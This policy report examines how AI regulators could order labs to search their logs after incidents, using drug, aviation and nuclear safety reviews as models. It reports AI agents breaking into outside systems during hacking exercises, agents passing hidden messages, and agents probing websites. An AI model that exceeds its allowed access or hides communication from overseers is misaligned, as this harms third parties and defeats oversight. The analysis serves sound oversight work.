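The outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic had access because the companies invited them. A drug regulator can, without an invitation, put the same question to every company with a drug in the same class and expect an answer. In December 2026 no authority clearly has that power over AI labs. The European Commission comes closest, and bills in the US Congress would create part of that power.

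### Why drug companies answer

A company needs a licence to sell a medicine. Under the EU's medicines directive, regulators must suspend, revoke or change that licence if they conclude that the medicine is harmful or that its risks outweigh its benefits. They can also ask at any time for data showing that its benefits still outweigh its risks, and the company has to answer fully and promptly. A company that ignored the nitrosamine request in 2019 would have risked losing its licences for the medicines it had failed to check.

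The main powers in the EU and the United States are similar, with a few differences:

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting side effects | 15 days if serious, 90 days if not | 15 days if serious and not already on the label |
| Further studies | Regulators can require them | The FDA can require them |
| New warnings | Regulators can change the licence | The FDA can order a label change; the company first has 30 days to propose one or object |
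| Responsible person | Each company names one, who must live and work in the EU | No equivalent |
| Inspections | Yes; the company has seven days to hand over the description of its monitoring system | Yes |
| Fines | Up to 5% of yearly EU turnover, for medicines with an EU-wide approval | $250,000 per violation of an order on studies or warnings, rising to $10 million in one case if it continues (before inflation) |
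| Stopping sales | Suspend or revoke the licence | Withdraw approval after a hearing, or suspend it at once if the hazard is imminent |

Both systems let a regulator act on a whole class of drugs. In September 2013, the FDA used these powers to require new warnings and further studies from every manufacturer of long-acting opioid painkillers. In the EU, if several drugs raise the same concern, the regulator encourages their makers to run a joint study.

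The responsible person would be useful in a look-back, because this person has to know where the company's safety data are and answer for the system that collects them. A named person with this job might have kept Anthropic from overlooking transcripts in July, or might have told OpenAI's leaders about the message board.

AI labs have no comparable licence to lose. A regulator could pressure a lab by blocking a model's release, but the summer's incidents all happened during tests, and a lab can keep testing a model it isn't allowed to sell.

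### The EU's AI Act

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the EU market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

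A developer whose model poses a "systemic risk" has to track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident mostly by its consequences: death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that each category requires harm that has already happened, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. If an agent broke into a company's systems and copied a few hundred rows of data, that might not count as a serious incident.

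The general-purpose AI code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, is more helpful. It sets a reporting deadline for each kind of incident: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the rest. A break-in by an agent probably belongs in the five-day group. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way.

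These deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a lab that never searches its logs may never find out. The code asks signatories to look for incidents, but it suggests sources such as press reports, social media and incident databases, which would not have revealed a break-in that even the victim had missed.

The Commission can demand documents from a developer and any other information it needs to check compliance. It can also evaluate a model itself and, if it finds a serious risk, require changes or have the model withdrawn. It can send the same request to every developer on the same day. Whether it could make them search old transcripts is less clear, and nobody has tested it. The Commission could argue that a developer cannot "keep track of" incidents without looking for them, and a developer could answer that the Act obliges it to hand over information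 it has, not to create more.

Another weakness is that the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A lab might have to report an incident during an internal test of a model it already sells. It would have a much better argument for not reporting one that involved an internal research model. Such models did most of the damage at Hugging Face and caused one of Anthropic's incidents.

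### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Large developers must also send regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

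However, most of the definition depends on harm, and "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users but falls far below both thresholds. The law also doesn't provide for adding up smaller incidents with a common cause. EU rules require banks and other financial firms to do this for failures in their computer systems.

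Only one part of the definition applies without confirmed harm. It requires a developer to report a model that deceives the developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have disagreed with the state about whether its agents' hidden messages qualified. Anthropic's incidents almost certainly did not, because Mythos 5 misjudged where it was but hid nothing from Anthropic.

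New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the act's definition of an incident is close to California's and that both states generally require actual harm. Neither law expressly lets the state order one lab to search its logs because of what happened at another.

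### What the White House can ask for

The federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. On August 4, it met OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others about a framework for reviewing advanced models before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes the result as a new voluntary framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the text, which only companies that might take part would see. Outsiders therefore can't check whether it mentions incidents. Even if it does, a review before release would be an awkward way to handle incidents during training.

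Six companies signed the public White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Under its four commitments, each company sets up internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor, and a committee of its own board to receive all the reports. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the controls cover training as well as deployment and are meant to ensure that models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways. Mascellino also reports that the accord creates no regulatory requirements and that President Trump called it morally binding.

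In early December the companies agreed to hire an auditor and form the internal team by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord may still be the quickest way to start a look-back in the United States. The government's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, got Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX to accept the same deadlines. The task force could ask all six to run the same search. Any of them could refuse, but each would know that its competitors had received the same request, and a refusal would be embarrassing if it became public.

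| | Must labs report incidents? | Can the authority demand logs? | Can it make other labs search? | Are internal training and tests covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, mostly after serious harm | Probably, to check compliance | Untested | Partly; doubtful for models never released |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, mostly after serious harm | No express power | No | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, mostly after serious harm | No express power | No | Probably, as in California |
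| White House accord | Only to the company's own board | No | It can only ask | Yes |

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could fill part of the gap with an older power. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer specific questions in writing and under oath, without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent, about chatbots that act as companions. It could also ask every large lab how many of its runs had reached an outside system without permission. But the FTC normally uses these orders for studies, which are slow, and a lab might answer only from what it already knew.

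### The bills in Congress

Most of the recent AI laws and bills concern developers' plans. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies an emerging consensus around making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks that explain how they will manage risks. A look-back examines past events, so it doesn't fit easily into this approach.

The original FRONTIER Act is the most detailed public text. It went to a House committee on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its main sponsors were Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

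The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Such incidents include "loss of control" of a model, even if no one is hurt. The report would have to state whether the incident involved internal use. Had this rule been in force, Anthropic would have had to report its July findings by about July 27, if they counted as loss of control, and Google would have had to report by early August. However, the bill does not define "loss of control", and Anthropic first described its incidents mainly as operational failures.

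The reports would go to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, who would have to limit access to staff with a specific need to see them. Congress would get only anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2028. The under secretary would have learned about Google's cases seven weeks before the public did, but the bill creates no process for warning other labs. This is the bill's biggest flaw for look-backs, since they start with a warning.

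The bill would require large developers to have an annual audit. The very largest would also need an "independent verification organization", licensed by the government, which could see unredacted records and question staff. The organisation would report at least every six months and describe any limits on its access. If it worked for several labs, it could notice that they had the same problem, but confidentiality rules might prevent it from telling them.

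The July text already contains some parts of a look-back system. Large developers would have to register and name three contacts, one of them responsible for answering inquiries, so the government would know whom to ask. Fines for breaking the reporting and audit rules could reach $1 million per violation per day. But the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists no power to order a search of logs. The bill's emergency orders could restrict the use of a model, and the government might make a search one of the conditions for lifting an order. However, these orders require an imminent catastrophe on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion, and none of the summer's incidents came near that.

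Three proposals were on the table by December 4. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model, and would rely on independent organisations to do the verification.
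- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal as well as external use. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

Their comparison mentions no power to order look-backs in any of the three. The MONITOR Act would create the nearest thing to a drug licence, and a regulator might ask for a search of past logs before approving the next model. The SAFE AI Act would put evaluators inside every lab, and they could learn of an incident at one lab and look for it at the others. They would be better placed to do this than anyone is now, if the final law let them read past logs and share what they found with each other. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to take effect.

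Liability could encourage labs to search their logs, but it could also discourage them, because a victim could use what a lab finds against it. Without a duty to search, liability would probably not achieve much.

Other proposals deal with reporting. The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a U.S. House bill that Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026, would require certain developers to report incidents to the commerce secretary. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft Great American AI Act would let an event count as a critical incident even if it caused no actual harm, but would leave out California's category of models that deceive their developers.

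On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising among other things to alert one another to serious incidents. The Call has no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google and Meta, which both had cases in the summer, did not sign, and neither did the United States or China. An alert could lead a willing lab to search its logs, but the Call does not require anyone to search or to report what they find.

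Gomez and colleagues propose a rule that would suit these alerts better than a test of harm. The last of their eight criteria for handling an incident is whether a near miss has revealed a type of failure that also affects other systems. If so, others should at least get an alert. When they tried the criteria on ten incidents, this criterion applied to an exposed database on a platform for agents. The exposure had done little harm but could have done a lot.

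### Grounding aircraft and questioning reactors

Aviation regulators can order checks of every aircraft that may share a fault found in one. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition in one product, such as an aircraft or engine, that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The directive describes the required inspection or repair and sets a deadline, after which nobody may fly an affected aircraft until the work is done.

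On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused door blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft with the same panel until airlines had inspected them. Within days, Alaska and United found loose parts on other aircraft. Later that month the FAA recommended that airlines also check an older model, the 737-900ER, because it had the same kind of panel.

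Drug regulators can recall a batch or suspend a licence, but they can't require someone to inspect each pill before it is used again. An airworthiness directive can require this for each aircraft, and it binds the operator as well as the manufacturer. A similar order in July 2026 might have forbidden any lab to run agents in Irregular's exercises until it had searched the earlier runs. The order would have been quick to write, and each lab would have had a strong reason to finish the search.

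The FAA could act in a day because it knew which aircraft had the panel and what inspectors should look at. This approach suits a problem with a contractor or piece of software that labs share. It would be much harder to use on a behaviour with an unknown cause, because the order would have to stop a large share of the labs' work and nobody could say what inspection would be sufficient.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a power that works better under uncertainty. It can require reactor operators to answer written questions under oath so that it can decide whether to change, suspend or revoke their licences. It doesn't have to find that an operator has done anything wrong, although it generally has to justify the burden. The NRC can also issue a formal "demand for information" to decide whether to take enforcement action. It can act in response to events abroad, too. In March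 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident in Japan, it sent letters requiring all US power reactor operators to inspect their plants' defences and reassess the risks from earthquakes and floods.

An earlier case is closer to a look-back. After inspectors found cracked nozzles at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, the NRC asked operators of all similar reactors in August 2001 about the condition of their nozzles and their plans to inspect them. The operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio persuaded the NRC to let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The operator had given the NRC false information about its earlier inspections, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

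An EU drug company can also face a fine for misleading a regulator, but it does not normally swear to its answers in a class review. Having to swear makes it riskier for an official to sign "we found nothing" without checking. The oath did not prevent the false answers in Ohio, though, and the NRC learned the truth only from a physical inspection. Sworn answers from labs would therefore still need outside checks.

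I think the nuclear regulator's power is the better model for most AI incidents that trigger a review. It would let a regulator ask every lab what it had searched and what it had found before anyone understood the cause. The regulator could reserve aviation-style orders for cases where it can identify the faulty component.

### Who should run it?

A power to order searches is useful only if somebody can write the case definition, send it out quickly and combine the answers. There are four plausible candidates:

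| Coordinator | Authority | Speed | Confidentiality | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Could compel answers, if given the power | From a day to many months | Legal protections, but labs fear enforcement | Stops at its jurisdiction |
| Industry body | Only what members agree to | Potentially hours | Members are competitors | Any company that joins |
| Independent evaluator | Depends on each lab's consent | Days or weeks | Good, under contract | Any lab that invites it |
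| Shared supplier | Can stop its own service | Very fast for its own customers | Bound by customers' contracts | Follows its customers |

The shared supplier can act first, as Irregular did in July. It should keep that job, and its contracts should preferably require it to warn all customers at once. But it has a commercial interest in how people describe the problem, and it knows nothing about a lab's other work.

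The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could send a case definition to all its members on the day of an incident. Amazon and Meta joined later, and in 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. But the Forum would be a poor judge of its members' answers, because they fund it and any of them can decline to take part. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found that health care's reliance on voluntary reporting had led to missed incidents and data that nobody could compare.

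An independent evaluator such as METR would be more credible, and it already has people in two labs. It could run the same query in both and publish a combined total. However, it has no authority at a lab that has never invited it.

Only a regulator can make an unwilling lab answer, but fear of punishment may make labs less candid. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries and found that systems rarely both help companies learn and hold them accountable. Fewer people will send voluntary reports to an agency that can also fine them. Aviation has separate channels, including at least eight voluntary programmes for groups such as pilots and technicians. CSET also recommends several channels, plus an independent agency to investigate serious incidents.

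A regulator and an evaluator should probably split the work. The regulator would issue the order and set the deadline, and the evaluator would write the query, collect the results and check a sample. The regulator would get the name of any lab that refused to answer or found an unreported victim, but would not automatically be told about every near miss. Until a law authorizes such an order, the Forum or the White House task force could send the request, but labs could ignore it.

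### Competitors comparing notes

Competition law restricts what rival companies can tell each other and agree to do. Warning other labs that agents are escaping through a particular software flaw should raise few problems. Sharing how many training runs each lab made last month is riskier, because rivals could use the number to estimate how much computing power a lab has and when its next model will be ready. An agreement among labs to stop selling a product until they had all finished searching their logs would be riskier still, even if their reasons were good.

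An intermediary can solve much of this by collecting the figures and publishing only totals. Under a rule of thumb written for health-care surveys, US competition authorities generally left an exchange alone if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each figure combined at least five companies, with none contributing more than a quarter. The authorities withdrew that guidance in 2023. A look-back would have struggled to meet it anyway, because there are few large labs and three-month-old results would arrive too late for the victims.

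A government order would help more, because each lab would be responding to a regulator and would not need an agreement with its rivals. Congress could also write an antitrust exception, as it did in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for companies exchanging information about cyber threats. A similar exception for look-backs should cover the case definition, the affected systems and the counts, but not prices or release plans.

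### Models that anyone can run

All these arrangements work only if the lab has the logs. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model, and other people run it on their own computers. The developer can search the logs of its own training and tests, but it never sees what its users' agents do. An order addressed to developers, as under the FRONTIER Act, would miss most of the model's use.

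An order covering open models would have to go to whoever runs the agents, much as an airworthiness directive binds the airline. But nobody has a list of the people who have downloaded a model, whereas governments keep registers of aircraft. Transluce has already found an agent whose model and operator are both unknown. The best starting point may be the cloud companies that run open models for many customers, though some of them keep no transcripts. The developer could also publish the case definition alongside the model, much as software companies publish security notices, so that any operator could check for cases.

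Many of the leading open models come from Chinese developers, whom a US order could not reach. A European order would reach them only if they offered the model in the EU. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Either country could use it to warn the other, but each government would still have to decide whether to make its companies review their logs. Aviation has a firmer arrangement. The country responsible for an aircraft's design sends its safety instructions to every country where such aircraft are registered, and those countries adopt them or decide on suitable action of their own.

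## How does drug-safety monitoring fail, and would log reviews fail the same way?

A regulator with the powers it needs can still miss a harm, or see it and fail to act. French regulators could have withdrawn the drug Mediator at any time, but left it on sale for about ten years longer than government inspectors later thought they should have. Agent logs would prevent some of the failures of drug monitoring but do little about others. AI also has a few problems that medicine does not.

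### Harms that nobody reports

Most side effects are never reported to regulators. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had collected data intensively to find as many side effects as possible. The median share that had not been reported to the official system was 94%, and the middle half of the studies fell between 82% and 98%.

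Doctors did not reliably report even serious reactions. In five general-practice studies, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in five of the eight hospital studies it was still 95% for serious reactions. Regulators can't work out the true number of reactions by multiplying the number of reports, because the share that goes unreported is too uncertain. Each report represents between five and six reactions if 82% go unreported, but 50 if 98% do.

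Reporting also varies a lot from place to place. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. The national programme had received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions to drugs. A comparison of the raw counts would therefore have reflected reporting habits more than the drugs themselves.

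A transcript doesn't depend on someone volunteering a report, so this failure mostly disappears for runs that a lab keeps. But somebody still has to read the transcript. In the January 2026 run, Anthropic's agent had accidentally given its target machine an address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the task impossible. It tried to abort, but a fault in the harness blocked the command, and it tried to give up seven more times. The log recorded these attempts and a break-in, but nobody at Anthropic looked at it until August.

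Labs can fix this kind of gap more easily than regulators can change doctors' habits, because a lab can count the logs it has not searched. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) note in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* that their earlier review found under-reporting was strongly associated with what professionals know and believe about reporting. Such attitudes don't affect how a program searches logs, but they can affect whether managers decide to run it.

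A lab that keeps no logs has to rely on complaints, so it faces the same underreporting as drug-safety monitoring. If customers report problems about as rarely as doctors report side effects, the lab will never learn of most cases.

Companies can also report a harm in a way that hides it. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented incidents of drug companies disguising the nature of the reactions they reported. A lab could do the same by filing a break-in under "unexpected network activity". An outsider would catch this by reading the transcript, but not from the lab's totals alone.

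### Counts that follow attention

In 2007 the maker of a thyroid hormone tablet used in New Zealand changed its inactive ingredients. The country's monitoring centre had received 14 reports of side effects from the drug in the previous 30 years. In the 18 months after the change it received more than 1,400, although tests showed that the new tablets contained the right amount of the hormone. In a 2009 *BMJ* article, Kate Faasse and colleagues attributed much of the increase to patients' worries and heavy media coverage.

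Slower changes are harder to interpret. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, reports to the FDA of serious drug reactions rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times as fast as outpatient prescriptions. Either drugs were doing more harm or people were reporting more of it, and it's impossible to tell which from the reports alone.

The number of reports may also depend on how long a drug has been on the market. In 1984 J. C. P. Weber noticed that reports about new anti-inflammatory drugs in Britain rose for about two years after launch and then fell. Analysts came to treat this "Weber effect" as a general pattern, but when Keith Hoffman and colleagues examined 62 drugs that the FDA had approved between 2006 and 2010, most did not follow it. Little can therefore be inferred from a fall in reports in a drug's third year.

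Duplicate reports can create a false signal. If a doctor, a patient and a company all report the same reaction, one case can meet a threshold of three reports. Masking can hide a real signal, because a drug with many reports of a reaction raises the average that analysts compare other drugs against. Suppose 10 of a drug's 1,000 reports mention liver failure, compared with 600 of the 99,000 reports on all other drugs. The ratio of the two rates is 1.65, below the usual threshold of 2. If 400 of those 600 reports come from a single drug with 2,000 reports, leaving that drug out raises the ratio to 4.85.

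AI labs already have the problem of attention, in which closer monitoring produces more reports. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on September 26 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Anthropic's published total of break-ins during its own tests was still four. Both companies had added monitoring since July, which would have raised the number of incidents even if agents had behaved exactly as before. The article's summary described the scale as a sign that the companies had trouble controlling their systems, which may also be true. Without a definition of "incident", the figure can't be compared with any other.

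Publicity can also determine what labs search for. The July disclosures concerned hacking exercises, and so did Anthropic's first search. The agents that filled a German wiki with messages and probed government websites were mostly looking up information, and outsiders published those cases first. A well-known incident can thus mask a less familiar one, even though no one is calculating ratios.

Labs can correct for much of this by running the same search on old and new logs. Drug regulators have no similar way to correct for doctors reporting less diligently in 1998 than in 2005.

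### A warning in 2000, a withdrawal in 2004

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller from a class called COX-2 inhibitors. Merck hoped it would treat arthritis with less damage to the stomach than older drugs such as naproxen. The FDA approved it in May 1999. To demonstrate this benefit, Merck ran the VIGOR trial, which compared a high dose of rofecoxib with naproxen in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis.

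In the VIGOR trial, rofecoxib roughly halved the rate of serious stomach and gut problems compared with naproxen, but patients taking it had about five times as many heart attacks. Merck gave the FDA these results in June 2000 and argued that naproxen protected the heart, according to CBS News' *Timeline Of Vioxx-Related Events*. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was harmful or naproxen was protective. But to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

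The published paper made the problem easy to overlook. Berman (2021), in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, points out that the paper reported stomach results as rofecoxib's risk relative to naproxen's, but heart attacks as naproxen's risk relative to rofecoxib's. Readers therefore saw a relative risk of 0.2 for naproxen instead of about 5 for rofecoxib. In February 2001, FDA reviewer Shari Targum noted that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported Merck's explanation.

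| Who | What they had | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | VIGOR in full and all its other trials | Credited naproxen with the difference; withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004 |
| FDA | VIGOR's results from June 2000 | Obtained a warning on the label in April 2002 |
| *The New England Journal of Medicine* | The VIGOR paper | Published it in November 2000; issued an "expression of concern" in 2005 |
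| British family doctors | Records of prescriptions and heart attacks from 1999 | Nobody analysed the records in time |

The FDA took 22 months to issue its warning. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, scientists had urged the agency to ask for further safety trials, but it did not. The agency also could not yet order label changes or new studies for drugs already on sale. Congress gave it that power in 2007, largely because of Vioxx.

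Merck was in a better position to find out. Pooling its placebo-controlled trials in June 2001 would have shown 35% more deaths and cardiovascular events on rofecoxib, at the usual threshold of statistical significance. Outside researchers couldn't have done this, because Merck had not published all the trials. Berman concludes from internal emails that Merck knew of the risk while it was promoting the drug. Heinley (2006), a Merck employee, called any suggestion of improper conduct "simply false" in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*. The delay could have happened whoever is right, because even an honest company could have preferred the explanation that favoured its product.

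Merck was running a trial called APPROVe to see whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. The trial compared the drug with a placebo for up to three years and found about twice the risk of serious cardiovascular events in patients taking rofecoxib. Because of this finding, Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on September 30, 2004, more than four years after the FDA had received the results of the VIGOR trial.

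Health records might have settled the question sooner. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, examined past records from British family doctors. One analysis compared patients' use of rofecoxib in the three months before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with their use in earlier periods, and showed a raised risk within two years of the drug's launch. A second analysis, which compared these patients with similar ones who had not had such an event, showed it after three years.

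The two-year figure is probably too optimistic. Use of a new drug grows after launch, so any patient is more likely to have a prescription in a later period than in an earlier one, whether or not the drug does harm. The researchers also knew which drug and which harm to look for. Even if detection had taken three years, it would have come in 2002, two years before the withdrawal.

### The class review that followed

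The class review began only after the withdrawal, when trials of other COX-2 inhibitors also showed a risk. The FDA's advisers met for three days in February 2005. On April 6, *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Jenkins and Seligman, 2005) gave the agency's conclusion that all three approved COX-2 inhibitors raised cardiovascular risk compared with a placebo, but that the data were insufficient to rank them by risk.

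The evidence was inconsistent even for a single drug. In one trial, a daily total of 400 mg of celecoxib, which Pfizer sold as Celebrex, multiplied the risk by 2.5. In a nearly identical trial, the same daily total multiplied it by 1.1. Hardly any long trials had compared the older painkillers with a placebo, and most comparisons between those painkillers and COX-2 inhibitors showed no clear difference.

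Jenkins and Seligman concluded that the data best fitted a risk shared by the whole class, including the older drugs. They recommended a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind, on every prescription drug in the class, and asked the makers of the older drugs to analyse their own trials. They also recommended that Pfizer withdraw another COX-2 inhibitor, valdecoxib (Bextra), mainly because it caused dangerous skin reactions and had no proven advantage to offset them.

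An earlier class review might not have found much. If the FDA had asked Pfizer about celecoxib in 2000, Pfizer could truthfully have cited a trial of about 8,000 patients that found no more cardiovascular events with celecoxib than with two older painkillers. The more worrying celecoxib trial compared the drug with a placebo and followed patients for almost three years on average. A class review can only be as good as the records the companies already have. AI labs have an advantage here because an agent's break-in is recorded as soon as it happens.

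Labs can still misread those records, much as Merck did. In July, Anthropic said it was arguably reasonable for its models to believe that real systems were part of the exercise. It had not yet tested this explanation, which favoured the models, and it gave up much of it after running experiments over the next few weeks. Merck would have needed a long and expensive trial to test its claim about naproxen, so AI labs have less excuse than Merck did for leaving a comfortable explanation untested.

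### How Mediator stayed out of its class

Benfluorex, which the French company Servier sold as Mediator, is a clearer case of a class review that missed a member. Servier had sold the appetite suppressant fenfluramine since 1963. Early studies showed that benfluorex was also a powerful appetite suppressant in animals, according to IGAS, the French government's social affairs inspectorate. Servier instead emphasised its effects on fats and sugars, and brought it to market in 1976 as an add-on treatment for high blood fats and diabetes.

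The body turns both fenfluramine and benfluorex into norfenfluramine. The inspectors suspected Servier of wanting to hide this, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors. In 1997, doctors described heart valve disease in 24 women who had taken fenfluramine with another drug, as *Benfluorex and Unexplained Valvular Heart Disease* recounts. Fenfluramine left the market that year, but benfluorex stayed because it was officially classed as a different kind of medicine.

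Italy's regulator sent the European agency several detailed reports on Mediator (benfluorex) from 1998 onwards, and Spain's reported a case in 2003. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the inspectors concluded France should have withdrawn the drug in 1999. *Drug-Induced- or Rheumatic- Valvular Heart Disease in Patients Exposed to Benfluorex?* says it was no longer sold in Italy or Spain by 2005.

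France's regulator received reports of a dangerous lung condition in patients taking benfluorex, but at first judged them too few to amount to a signal, the government later told the lower house of parliament. By 2009 the regulator had more cases, along with two studies from a hospital in Brest, where the lung specialist Irène Frachon had been investigating the link to the drug. It withdrew benfluorex on November 26. *Echocardiographic Evidence for Valvular Toxicity of Benfluorex* later reported a randomised trial in which 82 patients on benfluorex and 33 on another diabetes drug developed new heart valve leakage. The odds were almost three times as high with benfluorex, though most of the leakage was mild and caused no symptoms.

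IGAS (2011) cites estimates of 500 to 2,000 deaths from Mediator. For *Enquête sur le MEDIATOR*, Bensadon, Marie and Morelle (2011) conducted about a hundred interviews and spent six weeks with files covering 40 years to work out what had happened. In 2021 a Paris court convicted the drug's maker, Servier, of aggravated deception and manslaughter, and fined the regulator for negligence.

This failure could easily happen with AI. A lab could keep an agent out of a review of "coding agents" by calling it a "research assistant", even if it runs on the same model and has the same tools as the agents under review. The remedy is to define the class by what agents can do and what they have in common, and to let someone outside the lab check which agents belong. Drug regulators could have used a blood sample to apply such a test to Mediator in 1997.

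### Alarms that were wrong, or half right

In May 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia. About 15,600 patients on the drug had 86 heart attacks, and about 12,300 others had 72. Those totals make the drug look slightly safer, at 0.55% against 0.59%. But the trials differed in length and in how they divided patients between the two groups, so Nissen and Wolski compared the groups within each trial. They estimated that rosiglitazone raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%, with a confidence interval from 3% to 98%.

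The FDA added a boxed warning that November. In 2009 GlaxoSmithKline published its RECORD trial of 4,447 patients, which found no overall increase in cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions. But doctors and patients in the trial knew who was taking which drug, and an FDA reviewer questioned how the company had classified some of the events. In September 2010 Europe suspended rosiglitazone, and the FDA restricted it to patients whose diabetes could not be controlled with other drugs.

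Researchers at Duke University then re-examined RECORD's cases and broadly confirmed its result. The FDA lifted most of the restrictions in November 2013 and the rest of its special controls in 2015. Europe did not bring the drug back. In 2020 Joshua Wallach and colleagues reanalysed data on individual patients from many of the trials. They found a clear increase in heart failure, which doctors already knew about, and a smaller, uncertain increase in heart attacks.

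Nissen and Wolski were right to issue a warning based on the data they had, much of which was public only because of a legal settlement. But two regulators with the same evidence reached different decisions in 2010, and the FDA took about three years to change its position.

The warnings about antidepressants may themselves have done harm. *Getting It Right* notes that in October 2004 the FDA warned that a common type of antidepressant might pose a suicide risk in adolescents. In the trials the FDA had pooled, about 4% of young patients on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo, and none of them killed themselves. Christine Lu and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2014 that antidepressant use among adolescents then fell by about 31% compared with the earlier trend. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, their stand-in for suicide attempts, rose by about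 22%, but suicides did not clearly change.

Critics objected that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts and that other data showed no similar rise. In 2024 a review led by Stephen Soumerai, one of Lu's co-authors, concluded that the warnings had reduced care for depression and that poisonings and suicides had increased. The fall in treatment is well supported, but the effect on suicide is much less certain because many other things changed in young people's lives over the same years.

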